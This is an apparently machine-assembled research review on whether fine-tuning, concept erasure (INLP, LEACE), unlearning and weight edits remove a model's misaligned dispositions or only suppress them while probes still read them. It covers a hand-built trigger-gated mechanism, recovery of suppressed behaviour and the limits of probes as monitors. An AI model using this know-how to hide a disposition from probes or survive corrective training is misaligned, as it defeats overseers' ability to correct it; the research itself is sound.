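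The difference of means, which projection edits usually delete, is a better starting point than a trained classifier's weights, but it isn't always enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of seven ways to choose a steering direction, including a probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently improved the model's success on new questions, though the evaluations were small. One adapter raised its reward during training but then did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

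### Readable but unused

A probe can also detect something that no later part of the model uses. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) built such a case by hand in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. He installed an attention head that marks a chosen token and, two layers above, a unit that responds to the mark, so that an edit takes effect only where that token appeared earlier in the text. A random direction can serve as the mark because the model uses only about a quarter of the stream's width, which leaves room for a signal that no existing component is set up to read.

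A probe along that direction would detect the mark whether or not the unit above it was present. Deleting the unit would stop the behaviour, and installing another such unit would bring it back. That would be suppression under the definition used here, and the probe would correctly indicate that something remained. But a probe gives the same reading for a leftover part of a disposition as for a signal that never had any effect.

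A measurement can also miss a connection that exists. Oskin compared what components write with what later components respond to. When he described the earlier components in terms of the output vocabulary and the later ones in terms of their own layer, the correlation was −0.02, which suggests no connection. When he described both in terms of the later component's layer, it was 0.28. A signal's direction also changes between layers. A signal written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the network. A probe fitted at one layer may therefore find nothing at another even though the information is still there.

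The layer where a probe reads a trait best may not be the layer that most affects the trait. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, probes for three personality traits in a chat model worked best at layers 20 and 21. The author then damaged or switched off parts of the model and compared the loss of each trait with the loss on science questions. The parts where sycophancy fell most relative to the science score included attention at layers 12 to 16, and the author puts the gap from the probes' peak at about six layers. But the largest effect came from the MLP at layer 18, only two or three layers below that peak. Agreeableness and risk-seeking never fell by more than the science score when the author damaged single layers. The experiment used one model and about 150 questions per score, so it is better evidence that the two locations can differ than of how far apart they are.

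### Erasing a concept from the activations

Deleting one probe's direction usually leaves other directions that can still be used to predict the property. In the brain-recording example, if the noise is Gaussian, the best classifier would sort about 99% of examples correctly. After that classifier's direction, (1, 2), is deleted, the group averages still differ by (2.4, −1.2), and a new classifier gets about 90% right.

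Concept erasure methods aim to prevent any linear probe from detecting a concept in a model's activations. INLP (iterative nullspace projection, 2020) trains a linear classifier, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance. This can delete more than necessary. For example, two rounds would delete everything from two-dimensional activations.

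LEACE (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) does it in one step, with the smallest average squared change to the activations that an affine edit can achieve. For a property with two values, the edit is

h ← h − (⟨h − μ, u⟩ / ⟨v, u⟩) v

where μ is the average activation, v is the difference of means and u = Σ_h⁻¹v. The edit measures the property along the decoding direction and subtracts it along the encoding direction. Afterwards the two groups have the same average.

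If the groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, than one that gives every example the same score. Any linear probe gives the groups the same average score, and by Jensen's inequality, replacing each example's score with that average can't increase the loss. The result holds exactly for the distribution used to compute the averages and only approximately for new examples.

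The guarantee applies to a linear probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a cut-off at zero sorts four of the six values correctly. Nonlinear functions can do better. If one group is the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other is (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are zero, but the product of the coordinates separates the groups perfectly. The MLPs in later layers are nonlinear and can compute such functions. Later layers can also copy the information from other token positions, where it was not erased.

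A further problem is that, even in a linear model, LEACE can stop a linear probe from telling prompts apart without removing the disposition. Suppose that prompts which bring out bad advice have an average activation of (2, 1), that harmless prompts have an average of (0, 1), and that the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the average b is 2.0 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. LEACE moves both averages to (1, 1), so the average b becomes 1.4 for both. The tendency towards misaligned answers is still there, and it has grown on the harmless prompts. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe can't distinguish the two groups, but this doesn't limit how the model behaves on either.

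### What a reading supports

If a probe's reading is unchanged after an edit, the activations have the same component along u as before, on those inputs and at that layer and position. An edit cannot change the reading of a probe placed before the edited layer, so an unchanged reading there is no evidence about the edit's effect. If the probe is placed after the edited layer and the behaviour has stopped, an unchanged reading gives some reason to suspect suppression, because the model still represents something that used to accompany the behaviour. But a model that never had the disposition may give the same reading, perhaps because it can recognise bad advice, so the reading is more useful alongside one from a reference model.

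A changed reading shows that the edit reached the activations along u, but not that the behaviour changed or that the information is gone. A new probe fitted to the edited model's activations can show whether the information has only moved, and a nonlinear probe can detect some of what a linear one misses. Even if neither probe finds the information, the behaviour may not depend on it, as when b stayed at 0.8 after u was deleted.

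To connect a probe with behaviour, an experimenter has to change what the probe measures and record what the model then writes. The experimenter can push the activations along u and, separately, delete u, using random directions of matching size as a control. In the worked example, each unit of push along u raises b by 0.6. If the side effects on unrelated text are equal, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, a direction is less likely to appear effective merely because it disrupts the model more.

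An advantage of swapping activations between two matched inputs is that the model itself produces every value used. Li, Zheng and colleagues use pairs of sequences that match in everything relevant to the reward and differ in one other property. They swap the activations and record how the model's decisions change, which measures, without a probe, how much the model uses that property. They found that fine-tuning can stop the model from using the property even when a probe still reads it easily.

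An experimenter can also restore parts of the old activations in an edited model. If an edit moved h from (2, 1) to (2, −2.5), restoring the component along u changes nothing, because that component is still 2. Restoring the second coordinate to 1 brings b back to 2.0. This shows that the edit acted outside the probe's direction and that the later layers would still produce the behaviour if they received the old activations.

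If steering a model along a direction produces misaligned answers, that shows the direction can cause them, but not that the model normally relies on it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors producing the same behaviour, and other work in which steering operated through "dormant pathways" away from where the information appeared to be. Deletion and swapping are better tests of what the model normally relies on, though their results can also depend on context. When Hu, Wang and colleagues presented the answer options in four different orders, 28 of the 32 rewordings that caused errors did so in only one order. They computed a new direction for each order, and these directions repaired 16 of 37 errors. They did not test whether a direction from one order would work in another.

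## Behaviour that stops while its representation remains

Ordinary fine-tuning can stop a behaviour while a probe gives the same results as before. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found this in small transformers that count letters in a string. They fine-tuned a model that could count the letter a to count b instead, on data in which b often occurred exactly once more than a, so adding one to the old count often gave the right answer. They call a small addition like this a "wrapper". Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old behaviour. They also fine-tuned story-writing models to stop using plot twists. Two of these models then put a twist in 12% of stories, the same share as a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the two models reached 56% and 44%,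 compared with 31% for the model pretrained without them.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), preference training, which makes the better of two continuations more likely, lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The MLP vectors that promote toxic words hardly changed, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated those vectors less. When the researchers multiplied by ten seven of the vectors that control this activation, the score rose to 0.458.

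Neither experiment shows how long the old mechanism would survive if fine-tuning continued. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by tracking behaviour and representation together for up to ten million steps.

### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues trained their models on an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. In the main experiment, each sequence begins as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and four rounds of this produce the 16 tokens the model sees. At each level, every symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the choices that produced them. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

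The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. This second stage did not explicitly penalise the use of deleted rules or introduce new ones.

The researchers measured behaviour by having the model generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and counting how often it used a deleted rule. At the start, it used one about half the time, as expected.

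To measure the representation, they took a sequence x and replaced one kept rule with a deleted synonym, which gave a new sequence Rx. The symbol behind the altered tokens was the same, so the prediction for the last token should have been the same too. They compared the model's final activations for the two sequences:

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)]

Here ĥ is the activation vector with each entry rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, d is its length (512), and E is an average over many sequences. A q near 1 means the model represents the deleted rule and its synonym almost identically. For comparison, the researchers also computed q after replacing the symbol itself with a different one. If q for the deleted rule and its synonym falls to this level, the model no longer represents the deleted rule as another way of writing the same symbol.

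They also fitted a linear probe to identify the symbol, using only sequences made with kept rules, and tested it on sequences containing deleted rules. Guessing would be right one time in 24. They fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, so an outdated probe can't explain a fall in accuracy.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

The share of deleted rules fell quickly from about half to almost zero. Both q and the probe's accuracy were still close to 1 at that point and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

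Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model still used what the probe detected. They wrote the context with deleted rules but chose a last token that the kept rules allowed. Long after the model had stopped generating deleted rules, it still predicted this token about as well as possible. Its predictions got worse only when q began to fall.

However, the deleted rules did not return when the researchers used some of them in the first half of a sequence and let the model finish it. Almost every rule in the second half was one that had not been deleted. In the GPT models of Dubiński and colleagues, by contrast, prompts resembling the original training data brought back misaligned answers.

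The two changes take different amounts of time because the weights move in different ways. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If a gradient keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes vary at random from batch to batch, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

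t ≈ D/η for a persistent gradient

t ≈ (D/η)² for accumulated noise

With a learning rate three times lower, suppression takes 3 times as long and the loss of the representation takes 9 times as long. If they originally took 100 and 100,000 steps, they would now take 300 and 900,000, and the ratio between them would grow from 1,000 to 3,000. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate therefore helps preserve the representation while delaying suppression much less.

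The researchers tested this with three learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. They found that the curves for generated rules coincided when they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate η, while the curves for q and the probe coincided when they multiplied it by η². Late in training, the weights' distance from their starting values grew in proportion to √t, as it would if noise were accumulating.

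Suppression took longer for rules nearer the top of the hierarchy. With three rules kept per symbol, each level took about √3 (1.7) times as long as the one below it. The proposed reason is that deleting a higher rule changes the probability of any single next token less, which makes the first gradient weaker. This explanation is incomplete, because it accounted for the timing only at the lowest level in a simplified model that couldn't form new features.

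Besides noise, continued suppression could explain the slow change. Training might damage the representation by continuing to push down the probability of the deleted rules after the model has stopped using them. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 nats below the highest score. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q and the probe's accuracy fell on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that continued suppression did not damage the representation.

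Another test pulled the weights back towards their original values θ₀ at every step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. A strong pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 1 for the whole run, yet the model stopped generating deleted rules as quickly as it had without the pull. Lee and colleagues suspect that a similar constraint left their toxic vectors intact, because preference training usually penalizes departures from the original model's predictions.

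Weight decay, a common training setting, instead pulls the weights towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. When this was shorter than the time noise needed to remove the representation, the model lost the representation sooner.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues tested how easily the behaviour returned by retraining the fine-tuned models on the full grammar and counting the steps until the share of deleted rules reached 45%. Rules at the upper three levels returned much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them while the representation was intact, but only rules at the top level did so once it was gone.

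Relearning time began to rise while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and reversing this took more steps. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, even with the representation intact. Slow relearning can therefore reflect strong suppression instead of removal. These times come from a single training run, and a random network isn't an ideal reference, since it hasn't learned the kept rules either.

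### French, Turkish and Python

The same researchers repeated the experiment with natural language and a better reference model. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped generating French well before step 100.

The test of the representation compared the model's activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. If the two become very similar, the model has probably lost much of its ability to represent what a French sentence means. They became very similar only after step 100. Until about that point, a French context helped the model predict English text as much as an English context did, but later it gave almost no help.

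The researchers then trained the model on both languages again. If it had been fine-tuned on English alone for only 100 steps, it recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had only ever seen English took to learn it. By the definition used here, ordinary fine-tuning had come close to removing French.

A thousand steps is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the text used in pretraining. So the representation outlasted the behaviour, but by a much smaller margin than in the grammar. English and Turkish gave similar results despite their very different syntax, so the pattern doesn't depend on two languages sharing most of their structure. The researchers tested the predicted effect of the learning rate only in the grammar.

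Results from larger models are weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files with a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar gap between behaviour and representation only "in limited cases". Both models are still small and had no chat training, and the tests covered only formatting. None of these experiments tested a disposition such as giving deceptive advice, and none used reinforcement learning, which developers also use to shape the behaviour of deployed models.

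### A feature behind a threshold

A much smaller network makes it possible to see exactly where a suppressed signal goes. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them:

h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the input x, and the decoder reconstructs it using weights U and biases b. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions in the compressed space, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's. This raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046.

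The researchers instead held the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to keep B's output low. Suppose B, at strength m, adds m to its output's score, and training has lowered the bias to −1.5. Since m is at most 1, the score never exceeds −0.5, so ReLU returns zero. Setting the bias back to 0 makes the output equal to m again.

The measure of recovery was how often an input containing B got a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 trained networks, the average was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring B's bias to its earlier value, with no other change, raised the average to 0.815. Recovery was still partial. With a cut-off that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B.

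A larger output does not by itself show recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced negative scores with their absolute values, B's output also grew, but the measure fell to 0.159 because inputs containing only A now gave larger outputs than inputs containing only B. Similarly, an intervention that makes a language model give harmful answers to every prompt hasn't necessarily recovered the model's earlier disposition.

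The representation in this experiment was certain to survive because the encoder was fixed. When the researchers let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of the vector that B adds to h shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left detection at chance. Restoring the bias also failed to recover detection in a deeper network with a trainable middle layer, where detection was 0.787 before suppression and 0.538 afterwards, with the bias restored. With a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, suppression made the output about 20 times smaller but left detection almost unchanged at 0.851. The smaller output still carried the signal, and restoring the bias only amplified it.

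To find out why B's signal weakened, they started from the suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained it in three ways. Training with a loss that included only the other 15 outputs shrank B's vector from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the vector stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's output reduced it only slightly, to 0.176.

B's presence says nothing about the other features, so its contribution acts as noise in their reconstruction. Let v be the vector B adds to h, σ² the variance of B's strength, n the number of outputs, and H a matrix describing how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction of h. If everything except v is fixed and the other outputs respond linearly to B, their loss is

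L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

The last term is the cost of interference. Gradient descent reduces it by shrinking v in every direction that affects the other outputs.

This may also help explain why representations in the grammar lasted so long. The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data, much as B was absent from the inputs when its vector stayed at 0.2, so there was no consistent pressure to weaken them. Corrective training for a misaligned model usually includes ordinary questions, which may activate whatever produces the bad answers. The representation could then weaken sooner, but neither study tested this.

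The weakened signal was still present. A linear probe found almost nothing, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the activations lowered its score to chance. These networks are tiny, and the bias repair requires a saved copy of the old value. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

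### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden representations in larger networks that had supposedly forgotten a class of images. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one, either birds or petrol pumps. They identified the features most specific to the forgotten class using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

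They then ran the same image through the original and edited models and changed each of these features in the edited model to

new value = e + 10(o − e)

where e is its value in the edited model and o its value in the original. The remaining layers of the edited model processed the result. With the change made at layer 10, eight of the 12 methods classified more than 80% of images from the forgotten class correctly, on both datasets. Most had scored zero or close to it before the change.

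Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class, but their control weakens this conclusion. One of the eight was a model retrained from the pretrained version without any bird images. In their test, its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 99.4%. They attribute this to general visual features learned in pretraining, which is plausible. But this model is the natural reference for the others, so the test doesn't show that a method leaves anything extra behind if it does no worse than the reference.

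The size of the intervention is also a problem. If a feature is 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the edited one, the intervention raises it to 8.2, far above the original model's value for that image. The original model also supplies the information about the image's content. High accuracy therefore shows that the edited model's later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that its earlier layers still produce that signal.

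A failure to restore the class is also hard to interpret. One method, EU-K, resets some of the network's layers, and its accuracy stayed at 0% wherever the researchers restored the features. They interpret this as deletion, but accuracy could also stay at 0% if the earlier layers still recognised birds and the reset layers no longer responded to the old features.

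## Why the choice of weight directions matters

The projection edit takes a direction u found in activations and deletes it from a matrix's output. This is the identity lift, because it uses u unchanged in the weights; Nadaf calls it the "naive lift". It would be the right choice if the probe read the stream immediately after the edited matrix wrote to it. Usually several layers lie in between, and they can turn the matrix's output into a component along u.

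### From a readout back to the weights

Let x be the input to a writer matrix W, and suppose that everything after W acts on its output as one fixed matrix J. The part of the readout that comes from W is

r = uᵀJWx

With a = Jᵀu this becomes aᵀWx, which is the sum of a_i W_ij x_j over every row i and column j. A small increase in the entry W_ij changes r by a_i x_j times the increase, so the gradient of r with respect to W is

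∇r = (Jᵀu)xᵀ

This gradient, the functional pullback of the readout, is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the readout fastest. On the output side it points along Jᵀu, but the identity lift deletes u.

If u = (1, 0), J has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and Wx = (0.2, 0.6), then JWx = (2.0, 0.6) and r = 2.0. The component of W's output along u is only 0.2. The other 1.8 comes from a later layer that multiplies the second coordinate by three and adds the result to the first.

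| Direction deleted from W | Wx afterwards | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.6) | 2.0 |
| u = (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 1.8 |
| Jᵀu = (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Deleting (1, 3) makes the readout zero for any output of W, though for this input it also happens to remove the whole output. If Wx were (1, 1), r would be 4, and the same edit would leave (0.6, −0.2), for which r is 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.

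Each layer adds its output to the stream, so J is the identity matrix plus a matrix K that describes what later layers add in response to W's output. The pullback direction is therefore u + Kᵀu. The identity lift is exact only if Kᵀu is zero, which means that later layers add nothing along u in response to W's output.

### Coverage

The later layer in the example also has a writer matrix. Deleting u from both matrices brings r to zero, just as deleting (1, 3) from the first matrix alone does, and it doesn't require knowing J. In general, a probe can read a component along u after the identity lift only if the editor skipped something that writes to the stream.

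Editing only some of the weights that write to the stream is a problem even if later layers convert nothing. The stream's component along u is the sum of contributions from the embedding and all the earlier writers. If the total is 2.0 and one writer supplies 0.1, removing that writer's contribution leaves 1.9.

After fine-tuning had made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned, Nadaf tried three weight edits that deleted persona directions, the directions in the activations linked to the misaligned persona. The model has 96 writer matrices, two in each of its 48 layers, and two of the three edits changed only six of them, at layers 18, 24 and 30. If all 96 contributed equally to the final stream, cleaning six would remove about 6% of the component. Real contributions are probably unequal. An editor can compute them by running the model and taking the dot product of u with each writer's output, then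 choose matrices that account for most of the total.

Full coverage also deletes u wherever the model uses it for something harmless. It guarantees only a zero readout, and the behaviour may still depend on other directions, as in the earlier example where b stayed at 0.8 after u was deleted.

### The limits of a gradient

In a real transformer, J changes with the input. Suppose that the later layer responds only when the second coordinate exceeds 1, so that

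r = y₁ + 3 ReLU(y₂ − 1)

where y = Wx. At y = (0.2, 0.6) the later layer is inactive, and the gradient with respect to y is (1, 0), the same as the identity lift. At y = (0.2, 1.5) the layer is active, r is 1.7 and the gradient is (1, 3). A pullback computed on prompts like the first would miss the route that carries most of the readout on prompts like the second.

The gradient is also accurate only for small changes. Deleting (1, 3) from y = (0.2, 1.5) leaves (−0.27, 0.09), which switches off the later layer and makes r −0.27 instead of zero. An editor could take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, but that amounts to fine-tuning the model to lower a probe's reading, and the reading might fall without the model losing the behaviour.

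Differentiating a measure of behaviour would be a better way to choose a direction. Nadaf's main measure is a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned continuation minus that of an aligned one, averaged over fixed prompts. Unlike a judge's count of bad answers, the margin has a gradient. Nadaf compared this gradient at the original weights with the first training step on several datasets. The cosine similarity was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, against about 0.000003 for a random direction. So a step on harmless chat pointed towards misalignment at least as much as a step on insecure code did.

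The finished updates that made three published models misaligned pointed along the margin's gradient five to seven times less than that first step on insecure code did, so the gradient at the starting point barely identifies them. A pullback computed on the fine-tuned model might do better, since that is the model an editor wants to change. Nadaf describes how to compute the pullback of a readout along the persona directions, which takes one backward pass per prompt, but did not build it.

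### Directions taken from the weights

An editor who has the weights from before fine-tuning can also choose directions based on what fine-tuning changed. This gives three more candidates for the weight basis, the set of directions along which an edit may act.

| Basis | How to compute it | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity lift | Use the activation direction u unchanged | What the edited matrices write along u | Later conversion into u, and unedited writers |
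| Functional pullback | Differentiate a readout or behaviour score with respect to the weights | Every route from those weights to the score, for small changes | Large changes, and routes that are inactive on the chosen prompts |
| Realized update | Subtract the original weights and, if needed, keep the top singular directions | Everything that fine-tuning changed | Which of the changes produce the behaviour |
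| Shared subspace | Combine the main output directions of several updates | What the fine-tuned models have in common | Parts of the disposition that each model writes differently |
| Contrastive difference | Subtract a well-behaved fine-tune's weights from a badly behaved one's | What differs between the two kinds of training | Changes that both runs made |

The realized update ΔW contains the whole weight change, but its largest parts may not affect the readout most. A singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of rank-one pieces σpqᵀ, where σ is the size of the piece, q is the input direction it responds to and p is the output direction it writes to. Each piece contributes σ(aᵀp)(qᵀx) to the readout. Suppose a has length one and the input gives qᵀx = 1 for two pieces. A piece of size 5 whose p has a cosine of only 0.01 with a contributes 0.05, while a piece of size 0.5 with a cosine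 of 0.8 contributes 0.4. Keeping only the top singular directions could therefore discard the piece that affects the readout most.

The update contains information about the training data in a form that another network can decode. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, trained a network to predict, from one layer's weights, which classes of images a vision model had seen during fine-tuning. For ResNet models, a standard type of image classifier, accuracy was 91.1% with the full weights and 96.8% after the researchers subtracted the weights of the shared starting model. Of the three other architectures, two showed a smaller gain and one showed none. These results don't show which part of the update to delete.

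Nadaf's write core is an example of a shared subspace, built from the adapters of the three published misaligned models, which were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. For each model, Nadaf collected the output directions that the adapter adds to the writer matrices of layers 12 to 35 and kept the four main ones. Nadaf then combined these 12 directions and kept the top eight as the core. This procedure is a loose test of sharing because it would return eight directions even if the models had nothing in common.

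Nadaf reports that fine-tuning puts roughly a hundred times more of its update into the core than expected by chance, and that the identity lift of the persona directions overlaps with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. Some concentration in the core is expected, because the core is a subspace built from such updates. Eight directions out of 5,120 would contain 0.16% of the update by chance, so a hundredfold excess would still put only about 16% of it in the core.

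The three models may also share effects of fine-tuning that have nothing to do with misalignment, such as the tone of short advice. Building a second core from models trained on harmless data would help separate these effects from misalignment, but Nadaf did not run that control. Shin and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason for caution. They let their method learn a common component to subtract from all the updates, and accuracy rose by a further 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on all four architectures. The common component was therefore of little use for telling tasks apart. But their image models had no common disposition, so the comparison with misaligned chat models is only suggestive.

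A contrastive difference deals with shared effects directly. With θ₀ for the original weights,

(θ_bad − θ₀) − (θ_good − θ₀) = θ_bad − θ_good

Subtracting one run's weights from the other's cancels their shared starting point and any change both runs made equally. The matched set of good advice makes this comparison possible for the medical data, and most of what the two runs learned about medical vocabulary and format should cancel. The difference still contains the random variation of both runs, and reducing it would require averaging over several pairs of runs. Contrastive weight steering, an editing method, adds or subtracts such a difference.

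### Finding a fact and changing it

Editing stored facts raises a related problem about whole layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding the layer that stores a fact shows which layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly.

The study located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in" so that the model loses the answer. The method then copies activations from a clean run into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The study edited facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP down-projection so that the model gives a chosen false answer, and repeated the edit at nine layers.

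The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so success varied too little in this experiment for tracing to explain much. But they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and three other editing methods, for which the layer explained much less of the variance. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, so knowing where a fact was stored didn't help much, even with erasing it.

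Their proposed explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a fact, but only some of them do. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact. The old association may still be present in other layers, in which case the edit would only have suppressed it. The experiments used short factual prompts and two models that are small by current standards, and they compared layers, not directions within a layer.

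### Where alignment training changes the weights

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, studied weight directions by comparing 14 chat or preference-trained models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their base models. For each matrix, they measured the share of the update's squared size that lies in a chosen 50-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. They divided this by the share expected for a random update, so a ratio of 1 means chance. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, even a ratio of 2 is only about 2.4% of the update's squared size.

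They used three subspaces. The input subspace contains the main directions of the activations entering a layer. The prediction subspace contains the directions that the unembedding (the final matrix, which produces token scores) responds to most strongly. The behaviour subspace contains the main directions in which the aligned model's final-layer activations differ from the base model's.

| Updated matrices | Input | Prediction | Behaviour |
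|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices, which read the stream | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Attention output and MLP down-projection, which write to it | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The query and key matrices, which attention uses to decide which positions to draw on, changed mostly along directions that were already prominent in their input. The writer matrices showed little preference for any of the three subspaces. The figure of 1.09 is the most relevant to the identity lift. It means that the directions in which activations had changed were hardly more common than chance in the updates to the matrices that write those activations. This comparison is imperfect because the behaviour subspace comes from the final layer, and earlier layers share its coordinates only approximately.

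The asymmetry follows from the form of the gradient. For any matrix, the gradient of the training loss is a sum over tokens of terms δaᵀ, the same form as (Jᵀu)xᵀ, where a is now the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Query and key matrices read from the residual stream, so the directions of their gradients in the stream are combinations of the activations a, whatever the training objective. For a matrix that writes to the stream, these directions are instead combinations of the vectors δ, which depend on the loss and on all the later layers.

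The gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream were largely concentrated in a few directions. During supervised fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, 50 of the 2,048 stream directions held 55 to 59% of the variance in δ. Those directions overlapped the prediction subspace by 0.026 to 0.029, barely above the 0.024 expected by chance. A search along the directions most important to the output vocabulary would therefore have missed nearly all of the update.

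The Adam optimiser rescales the update for each weight separately, which shifts it further from the gradient. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the fine-tuning gradients for query and key matrices had a ratio of 7.6 in the input subspace, but Adam's steps had a ratio of 3.1. An exact gradient of the training loss therefore does not give the direction in which training moved the weights.

The same model also showed this pattern late in its pretraining, and again when Ruscio and Thompson trained it briefly on ordinary text, on chosen answers and on preferences between answers. The pattern is therefore not specific to alignment, and an update's concentration in the input subspace doesn't show that the update carries a particular disposition.

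The pattern also does not show which matrices could carry a learned disposition. Ruscio and Thompson trained adapters on one group of matrices at a time, with equal numbers of trainable parameters. Adapters on the query and key matrices alone achieved 83% of the loss reduction achieved by adapters on all the groups. Those on the matrices that write to the residual stream achieved 98%, and those on the value and MLP input matrices slightly exceeded 100%. Training can apparently store much the same information in different places, as Hase and colleagues found for edited facts. The comparison used two random seeds and measured loss, not behaviour.

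### Deleting the direction of a word

Ruscio and Thompson also made weight edits that resemble the identity lift, but they took the direction from the unembedding matrix, which has a row for each token, instead of from activations. They averaged the rows for a set of target words, such as the names of capitals, continents and chemical elements, and scaled the result to a unit vector u. They then removed half of the component along u from both writer matrices at every layer.

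The log-probability of the target words fell by 3.0 and 3.4 nats in two base models and by 1.9 to 2.8 nats in six of eight aligned models. A fall of 1.9 to 2.8 nats makes a word about 7 to 17 times less likely. Perplexity on other text rose by at most 11%. Editing along random directions changed the target words' log-probability by no more than 0.02 nats on average.

This success shows that deleting an unconverted direction can work when the edit covers every layer. However, the edit had an advantage that a persona edit lacks. The model's last matrix responds to u directly, so anything a layer writes along u affects the target words' scores even if no later layer converts it.

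In another test on the small Pythia model, random edits of the same size as the real one in each matrix again did almost nothing. The researchers also split u into two roughly equal parts, one inside the prediction subspace and one outside it. Deleting the inside part lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.0 to 3.6 nats but doubled or tripled perplexity on other text. Deleting the outside part lowered it by only 1.3 to 1.5 nats, without measurably raising perplexity. The direction with the largest effect on a behaviour may therefore be a poor one to delete, because the model also uses it for other things.

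Two of the eight aligned models responded weakly. In one of them, a Mistral model, the log-probability of the target words fell by only 0.9 nats. Its tokenizer splits 13 of 32 sample target words into several pieces, so the averaged direction represented the targets poorly. When the researchers used a separate direction for each unsplit word, the log-probabilities of those words fell by 1.5 to 5.4 nats.

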